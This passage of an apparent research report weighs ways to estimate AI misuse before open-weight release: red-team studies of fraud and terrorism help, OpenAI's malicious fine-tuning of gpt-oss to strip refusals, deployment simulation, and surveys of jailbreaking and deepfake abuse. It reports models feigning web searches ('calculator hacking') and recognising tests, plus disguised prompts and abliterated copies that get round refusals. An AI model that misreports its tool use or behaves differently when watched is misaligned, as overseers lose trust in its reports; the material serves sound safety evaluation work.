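Even if a red team measured the 30% success rate perfectly, the forecast would still range from 30 to 3,000. Underestimating the success rate matters less, because even a rate of 100% would only slightly more than triple the forecast. If a decoy narrowed the estimated attempt rate to between 0.05% and 0.2%, the forecast would narrow to between 150 and 600.

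The attempt rate dominates like this only when the misuse is fairly easy, such as writing scam messages. For hard tasks, the success rate can be just as uncertain. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were released. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten tries. With so few tries, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The network had no active defenders, so the rate against a real company would presumably be lower.

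The success rate also has to reflect the skill of the people who will actually attempt misuse. Suppose 1,000 people try. If the 100 skilled ones succeed 90% of the time and the other 900 succeed 10% of the time, there will be 180 successes. A developer that applied an expert red team's 90% success rate to all 1,000 would expect 900.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an "uplift model" for estimating the risk from hosted models. It combines red-team results, tests of dangerous capabilities and threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the AI model and how. The red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A decoy could provide some of the evidence for the threat modelling. After an open release, getting past the refusals takes very little effort, so the forecast depends more on how many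 people try and how useful the answers are.

### Red-team evidence on fraud and terrorism

Researchers at AISI worked with law enforcement and policy experts to test how much models help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). In each test, they gave a model two prompts for each of six stages of a crime, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. One version of the prompts stated the criminal purpose, and another disguised it, for example as research for a security presentation.

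The team ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models. Another AI model graded each answer's "actionability" from 1, a refusal, to 6, a tool that could do the work with almost no human direction. Refusals and generic information, which scored 1 or 2, made up 88.5% of answers. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, which meant a criminal could use the material immediately. That share rose to 22.5% for two uncensored models, and this figure is more relevant to an open release.

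Disguising the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points, while simple jailbreaks made no detectable difference. Scores also hardly differed between prompts from a supposed amateur working alone and those from a supposed organised group. But the scores measure only the model's answers, and an organised group could presumably do more with the same answer.

These percentages are shares of answers, and each attempt in the study consisted of twelve prompts, so none of them can be used in the formula as a success rate per attempt. Suppose one usable answer is enough for an attempt to succeed. If the answers were independent, 22.5% per answer would mean about 95% per attempt. If the usable answers all came from the same few conversations, the rate per attempt could be as low as 22.5%. It could be lower still if a criminal needed usable help at every stage. For the fraud to succeed, the victim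 must also believe the message.

Mai and colleagues tested only text, used fixed prompts and didn't try advanced jailbreaks. The newest models in their study date from 2025. The results may therefore understate what a persistent criminal could get from a current open model.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed. Each prompt was a single question, without a jailbreak or a second try after a refusal.

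About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned about the danger but still answered. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Two models without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

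The averages depend on which requests the testers chose and how they worded them. The models complied with 17% of requests when the prompt stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when it claimed a research purpose. If nine in ten real requests openly stated a harmful purpose and the rest claimed a research purpose, the models would comply with about 20% of them, or about 40% if the proportions were reversed. A red team can't learn the real proportions from its own prompts. A decoy could show how people word common kinds of misuse such as fraud, but it would probably attract too few would-be terrorists to help with this benchmark.

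### Worst-case fine-tuning

Users can retrain an open model, so OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could before its release in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from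 hacking competitions.

The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The altered model still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it was a point ahead. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. The cybersecurity training achieved little, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. Without hints, neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

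OpenAI rates a model as "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. People then removed the refusals, as OpenAI had assumed they would. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of these "abliterated" versions.

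A worst-case test can settle a release decision without a misuse base rate in two situations. If even a skilled attacker can't get the model to do a task, the number of harmful successes will be close to zero however many people try. If the test shows that an attacker can succeed and a single success would be catastrophic, believing that at least one capable person will try is enough for the developer to decide against release. Among a million users, an attempt rate of one in 100,000 would mean that ten people try.

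A decoy adds little in either situation, because finding no misuse among a few thousand users can't rule out rare misusers. But for most everyday misuse, the developer needs the base rate. Many models can already write a convincing scam message, so the developer would learn little from a worst-case test of that skill, and the harm depends mainly on how many people use the model for scams.

The test can also underestimate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that attackers could use better tools. The weights remain public while those tools improve, so a limit OpenAI measured in 2025 may be too low by 2027. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

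OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with existing open models and found that it added only a little capability in biology. OpenAI did not retrain those other models, so the comparison probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to them. A more serious problem with relying on such comparisons is that, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

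The AI company Thinking Machines ran a similar test in 2026 on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks beyond what existing open models provide. The company also suggests assessing patterns of misuse by giving the public monitored access to future models before publishing their weights, which is similar to a decoy deployment but doesn't involve deception. It has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, and a misuse rate would be an obvious candidate.

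### How deployment simulation works

Red teams choose harmful or difficult requests on purpose, so their results don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI has tried to forecast this from conversations that people have already had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

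1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers weren't already tracking.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks the answers for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers it marks as bad is the forecast.
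5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the actual rates with the forecast.

For example, a user may have asked the old model to write a threatening message to a neighbour and been refused. The researchers delete the refusal and let the new model answer. If it writes the threat, its answer counts as misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with crime. The other nine were mostly dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

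Models can often recognise artificial tests, a weakness this method avoids. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a red team may underestimate how much help the model would give a real user. The standard tests covered things like scheming, coding and mathematics, though, and requests for criminal help may be harder to recognise as tests.

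### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease. OpenAI compared the simulation with its Challenging Prompts tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54%).

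The gap is a little less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the test prompts on that topic, so the tests predicted no change. Without these three cases, the score is nine out of ten, against seven out of ten for Challenging Prompts.

Across 60 pairs of forecasts and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the individual forecasts were accurate, because dividing every forecast by three would leave the correlation unchanged. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also hundreds of times more common than others, so a method that only ranked them correctly could score well.

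The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a lot in accuracy. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

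The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

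The team's prediction that the simulation would beat a simple forecast of no change from the previous model's rates, one of its main hypotheses, also failed. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The simple forecast did well because many of the rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

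This test is also a little weaker because the team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and replaced them after the release. Nobody had yet looked at the actual rates, so the researchers couldn't adjust the new forecasts to fit them. A developer using a decoy should also compare its forecast with the simple assumption that a new model will attract the same misuse as the last one. If the decoy's forecast isn't more accurate, the decoy may not be worth the expense or the deception.

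### Simulation with public conversations

A developer without a popular chatbot doesn't have a large set of past conversations to use. OpenAI tested whether public data could work instead by repeating the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had come for free access to older models.

Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. They are useful to an outside researcher who has nothing better, but they are weak evidence for a release decision.

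The difference between 1.75 and 2.44 doesn't isolate how much accuracy a developer loses by studying the wrong people, because the WildChat conversations were also several years old. The loss could also be much larger for misuse. Many of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a search, have little to do with the user's intentions, while an attempt to get help with a crime depends almost entirely on them. Selection bias could easily change a misuse rate by a factor of ten, so the small difference here is weak evidence that decoys would be accurate.

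### The users stay the same

In deployment simulation, researchers keep past users' messages fixed and change only the model's answers. This predicts how a new model will behave with those users, but it can't predict whom an open release will attract.

Suppose users ask for help with a crime in 100 of every 100,000 messages. The old model complied with 20 of these requests and the new one complies with 10 in simulation, so the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After an open release, the model attracts more people with criminal plans, and such requests rise to 500 per 100,000. Many of these people use an abliterated copy, and the original and its copies together comply with 400 of the 500 requests. The actual rate is then 40 times the forecast, even though the simulation predicted the original model's behaviour perfectly.

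The forecast also counts what the model produces, not what users attempt, so it can fall just because the new model refuses more often. A developer could instead have the grader classify users' messages to get a rate of attempts among its existing customers, but that wouldn't require the new model.

OpenAI's sample also excluded API traffic, conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. These gaps matter for misuse because someone planning a crime has good reason to choose one of these options.

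Users also adapt to what a model can do. People rarely keep asking a model that writes bad code for working malware, so old conversations may contain few such requests, and a better model could bring more. The simulation covers only one answer at a time, so it doesn't show whether a user would give up after a refusal or rephrase the request. Very rare events may not appear. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

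Simulation is harder still for AI agents, which read files, run programs and change things outside the conversation. This matters for stealth models because much of their traffic comes from coding tools. OpenAI tested simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees, using a second AI model to make up the results that the agent's tools would have returned. At first, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original code and records of past tool use, among other things, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer could use the same approach to see how far a new model would get with a hacking task, without letting it attack a real system.

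### Replaying a decoy's requests

A developer could combine simulation with a decoy. During the trial, the decoy would refuse dangerous requests and log them. Afterwards, the developer would remove the refusals from a private copy of the model, have that copy answer the logged requests, and ask experts to grade the results. The developer could then estimate how often the model succeeds at real people's requests, without giving those people the answers.

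Suppose ten of a decoy's 10,000 users attempt misuse, and the private copy produces usable help for three of them. The attempt rate is then 0.1% and the success rate is 30%. If both rates held after the release, 300 out of a million users would get usable help with misuse. But with only ten misusers, both rates would be very uncertain.

The developer would also have to protect or delete the answers, since they could include working malware. The replay would stop where the decoy refused, so it would not include the follow-up questions people usually ask after getting a useful answer. For serious misuse, those later questions may matter most.

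## What surveys of users' intentions and conduct measure

A decoy measures how many people attempt misuse only among those who turn up, and red-teaming and simulation do not measure this at all. A developer could also ask people directly in a survey. Survey researchers first choose the population they want to describe, then invite people from a sampling frame, which is a list or panel meant to cover that population. They can count how many people declined, whereas a decoy's operator never learns who stayed away. Respondents know they are taking part in research and have agreed to it. Researchers can also ask them why they did something, which is rarely clear from a log.

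The drawback of surveys is that they rely on what people say about themselves. This works well enough for common and fairly harmless behaviour, but it can fail badly for rare and shameful behaviour.

### Jailbreaking among British chatbot users

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports the most relevant survey. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The sample matched the population almost exactly on age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week and could earn £0.75 by completing a five-minute questionnaire. Removing careless answers left 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

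The questions about jailbreaking did not use the word. The first was whether a chatbot had ever deliberately refused a request, and 351 respondents said yes. The next was whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had at first refused. Of the 906 regular users, 114 had tried once and 117 several times. These 231 people are 25% of the regular users, or 28% of the 834 with reported answers about refusals. If the weekly users who didn't finish the survey were similar, about 9% of UK adults had tried it.

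Respondents could give more than one reason. Exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits (129 people), fun (121) and getting specific information (120) were about equally common. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

Men were twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (32% against 16%). People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried, as were the newest and the most experienced users. But when Grosse and Ebert put these and other traits into one statistical model, none predicted who would jailbreak. This gives developers less reason to expect that they can correct a decoy's sample by reweighting it on such traits.

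The sample was also less representative than it looks, because it came from Prolific's members, who signed up to answer questions online. Matching them to the population on three traits doesn't make them typical in other ways.

### Why jailbreaking is not the same as intending harm

Suppose a nurse asks about the lethal dose of a medicine, gets a refusal, explains their job and asks again. The nurse would count as a jailbreaker in this survey, along with someone planning a poisoning. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking".

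Of the 231 people who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, 111 did not name getting information as a reason, so they were apparently only playing or testing. The other 120 wanted an answer, but the survey had no question about how they would use it. The survey therefore gives no estimate of harmful intent. It doesn't give an upper limit either, because people can also misuse a chatbot without meeting a refusal. For example, someone can ask for a polite email from a bank and send it to steal passwords.

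Among 10,000 regular users like these, about 2,500 would have tried to get round a refusal at some point. Fewer would do so during a two-week decoy trial, but they could easily outnumber the ten misusers in the earlier example. If the developer counted every jailbreak as misuse, the measured misuse rate would mostly reflect users' curiosity.

### Admissions of harmful use

When researchers have asked people about harm they have done with AI, they have asked mainly about sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual images of real people. No published survey of the general public appears to include a question about whether respondents have used AI for fraud.

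*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US, in which 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without permission. The rate ranged from 2.6% in the US to 6.1% in the UK. People who made the images mostly said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and people who shared them mostly said it was for fun. Fewer wanted to destroy someone's reputation (22% of makers and 26% of sharers) or to make money (12% and 20%).

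These answers complicate the distinction between curiosity and intent. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity usually harms nobody, but someone who makes a fake nude of a former partner out of curiosity has already done harm. A developer should therefore use motive only to sort ambiguous requests.

Reports from victims offer a partial check. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in the same three countries said they had been victims (10.2% of men and 3.8% of women). That is about twice the share who admitted abuse, but the gap could arise even if no perpetrators lied, since one person can target several others. The two results seem to come from the same survey. If so, a respondent who ticked "yes" to everything would count as both perpetrator and victim, and the figures would support each other less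 than they appear to.

Such estimates vary widely among surveys of American teenagers. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Of these, 24 (2%) admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else, as did 1% of those under 18. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes a 2026 survey of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 8% said they had made AI sexual content. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) found that 55% of 557 teenagers in the same age range had used AI to make a nude image.

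Part of this gap comes from differences in the questions. Steel's 55% refers to images that teenagers made of themselves, and the 8% may include images of invented people. But the results also differed on a similar question about victims, which Thorn and Steel asked only about three months apart. In Thorn's survey, 6% of those aged 13 to 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, while 36% in Steel's said that someone had made such an image of them without their consent.

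A sixfold difference in three months is unlikely to reflect a real change. Steel showed 9,098 parents the questions, and only 967 let their child take part, so the families who agreed may have been very unusual. The panel company was supposed to invite 13-to-17-year-olds, but 264 of the 936 young people who started were outside that age range. This suggests that some respondents were not the people the researchers thought they had recruited. Steel's survey at least makes these problems visible by reporting the number of refusals.

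### False admissions

When misuse is rare, false reports of misuse are a bigger problem for surveys than the denials that critics usually worry about. Respondents may misread the question, click without reading, joke, or want to seem more daring than they are.

Suppose 0.1% of people truly misuse a model and all of them admit it, while 1% of everyone else falsely say they do. Among 100,000 respondents, there would be 100 true admissions and 999 false ones. The survey would give a misuse rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about nine in ten admissions would be false. This is the same problem that a classifier with imperfect specificity creates in a decoy's log. It nearly disappears when the behaviour is common:

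| True share | Share who say yes | False admissions as a share of all admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 16% |
| 25% | 25.8% | 3% |

Denials by misusers would not cancel out the false admissions. If half the misusers in the first row denied it, the survey would still give a rate of about 1.05%. A 1% rate of false admissions would explain little of the 25% of British users who said they had tried to get round a refusal. But it would account for nearly a third of the 3.2% for sexual deepfakes, and could account for all the admissions from under-18s in Thorn's survey.

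A false-admission rate of 1% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Of the 1,043 people who completed Grosse and Ebert's main questionnaire, 43 (4%) said that they did not use chatbots, although they had qualified for it by saying that they did. They contradicted themselves about something that carries no stigma. Grosse and Ebert removed these people, along with those who failed an attention check or answered too fast, but someone who gives false answers as a joke will pass such checks if they read carefully.

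Researchers can estimate how many respondents falsely answer yes by including a question to which the true answer is always no, such as whether they have used a chatbot that doesn't exist. If 0.8% say yes, most of a reported misuse rate of 1% could be false answers. This gives only a rough correction, because the people who falsely report using a chatbot may not be the same people who falsely report a crime.

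### Intentions and actions

A survey can include questions about future conduct to help forecast misuse after an open release, but people's predictions about themselves are often wrong. Paul reports for the British broadcaster LBC that, in a police-commissioned survey of 1,700 people, almost one in 20 had made some kind of deepfake and more than one in ten said they would make one. Both figures include harmless deepfakes. Some of the people who said they would make one may still do so, but others probably never will.

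Thorn found a similar gap on the victims' side. Among young people who had never been the target of a deepfake nude, 53% said they would report it to the police, but only 21% of victims had done so. The two figures come from different groups, and the second group had only 82 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Surveys of intentions can also underestimate misuse. Few people in 2021 would have said they planned to use a chatbot to write scam messages, since they had never used one that could. A survey about a model nobody has tried has the same weakness, and a decoy avoids it by letting people use the model.

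### Denial and list experiments

People who have done something forbidden may hide it even in an anonymous survey. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Prolific workers use AI to answer the studies they get paid for, and compared what they said with what they had done. Using AI this way is a mild form of cheating in studies that forbid it, though some studies allow it.

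Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI on a study at least once. A separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users agreed to share their chat histories and Prolific records, and the logs showed that 68% of them had done so. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those people behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all the surveyed workers had used AI on a study, about four times the share who admitted it.

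Forgetting and classifier errors, rather than lying, could explain most of that gap. The 408 had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who used ChatGPT for one question two years ago may have forgotten. With that many submissions per person, even occasional classifier errors would raise the share who appear to have used AI at least once. Only 13.5% of the 408 had used AI on 2% or more of their submissions, which is close to the share who admitted using it in the survey. Although most of the group had used AI, it had helped with just 1% of their submissions.

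To find out whether people were hiding something, Sehgal and colleagues gave another 1,996 workers a list experiment. In its simplest form, one group sees three harmless statements and reports how many are true, but not which ones. Another group sees the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second group's is 1.34, about 14% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement. A respondent's count doesn't reveal that the sensitive statement is true of them unless they report that all four are true.

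The harmless statements in this study concerned recent work, such as whether the worker's latest study had involved audio or video. Each worker answered two lists, only one of which contained the sensitive statement, and the researchers averaged the results from the two lists to make the estimate more precise. The estimate was 14.2%, slightly above the 11.3% from the direct question. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear evidence that anonymity made people more honest.

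List experiments rest on two assumptions, which *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report the total truthfully. Careless respondents break the second assumption and inflate the estimate, so a list experiment can increase the error from false admissions even as it reduces the error from denial. People who pick a total at random average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. If 2% of respondents did this, they would add one percentage point to the estimated rate, ten times a true rate of 0.1%.

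They also need very large samples. With almost 2,000 people, the 95% interval around the 14.2% estimate ran from 9.7% to 18.7%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points would require about a million respondents, and that error would still be as large as a misuse rate of 0.1%.

### Randomised response

An older technique uses a random device to keep each person's answer private. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner gives respondents a spinner, but a ten-sided die works the same way. The respondent rolls it where nobody can see. If it lands on 1 to 7, they say whether "I have tried to misuse an AI model" is true or false. If it lands on 8 to 10, they do the same for "I have never tried to misuse an AI model". The researcher hears only "true" or "false" and can't tell which statement the answer refers to.

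The share of people who answer "true" is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

where π is the true share of misusers and p is the chance of getting the direct statement, here 0.7. Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula from the section on logs, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to p. The die in effect makes each respondent a deliberately inaccurate classifier of their own conduct, with error rates the researcher knows exactly.

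Suppose 1% of 1,000 respondents are misusers and everyone follows the rules. Of the ten misusers, seven get the direct statement and answer "true". Of the 990 others, 297 get the opposite statement and answer "true". The total is 304 people, so λ is 0.304 and the formula gives (0.304 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.01, the correct 1%.

If there had been no misusers at all, 300 people would have answered "true". The whole signal is therefore four extra answers, while chance alone moves the total by about 15 in either direction. The standard error of the estimate is

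√[λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)] = √[0.304 × 0.696 / (1,000 × 0.16)] ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, which is more than three times the rate itself. The 95% interval would run from about −6% to 8%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a standard error of 0.3 points if everyone told the truth.

With Warner's randomized response method, a standard error of a quarter of the true rate would require about 210,000 respondents if that rate is 1%, and more than 20 million if it is 0.1%. Researchers could get more information from each answer by raising p, the probability that a respondent is given the sensitive statement, but respondents would then have less protection and so less reason to be honest. Warner illustrated the method with true shares of 50% and 60%, at which it can easily be more accurate than a direct question that many people answer falsely.

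When misuse is rare, even a few respondents who don't follow the instructions can also badly distort the estimate. Some may say "false" whatever the die shows, because "true" sounds like a confession. If 1% of people did this, the expected estimate in the example would fall from 1% to 0.24%.

### Combining a survey with a decoy

Surveys are a poor way to estimate a misuse rate of one in a thousand, but they can measure common things that a decoy's operator needs to know, such as how far the decoy's visitors differ from the public. The operator could put two or three questions on the sign-up page and ask a population sample the same ones. Suppose 60% of the decoy's visitors say they have tried to get round a chatbot's refusal, compared with 25% of regular chatbot users. By the earlier formula for arrival, people who have tried this are about 4.5 times as likely as others to come to the decoy.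 That would be a warning that the decoy attracts people who like to test limits, though the figure is not k for misusers.

A survey can also reach people who would never visit a decoy. Researchers could ask whether respondents run AI models on their own computers and whether they avoid hosted services for privacy reasons. Neither habit is embarrassing to admit, and if both are common enough, a few thousand answers would give the developer a usable estimate of how large a group its decoy had missed. The estimate would not show how many of that group are misusers, and a panel such as Prolific might still miss some of the most private people.

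After the trial, the developer could tell users what the decoy was for and invite a random sample of them to answer questions that help separate curiosity from harmful intent. Someone who asked for malware once might say they wanted to see whether the model would refuse, but a criminal could give the same answer, so the survey can't settle individual cases. It is more useful for finding which kinds of request are usually innocent. If 45 of 50 people who typed the same popular jailbreak said they had seen it on social media and wanted to try it, reviewers should hesitate to count it as misuse.

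With users' permission, the developer could also link each person's answers to their log, as Sehgal and colleagues did with a coded identifier. It could then check how many people who had asked for harmful help denied it, and how many harmless users claimed to have misused the model. Researchers lack these two error rates when they interpret an ordinary survey.

People with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse. Of the 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, 425 also supplied their Prolific records. Those who supplied the records and those who declined had used ChatGPT about equally often, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers couldn't check whether those who declined had cheated more, because that required the missing records. A developer would be slightly better placed. It would already have the logs of people who refused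 the interview, so unless they had asked it to delete their data, it could compare their rate of harmful requests with everyone else's.
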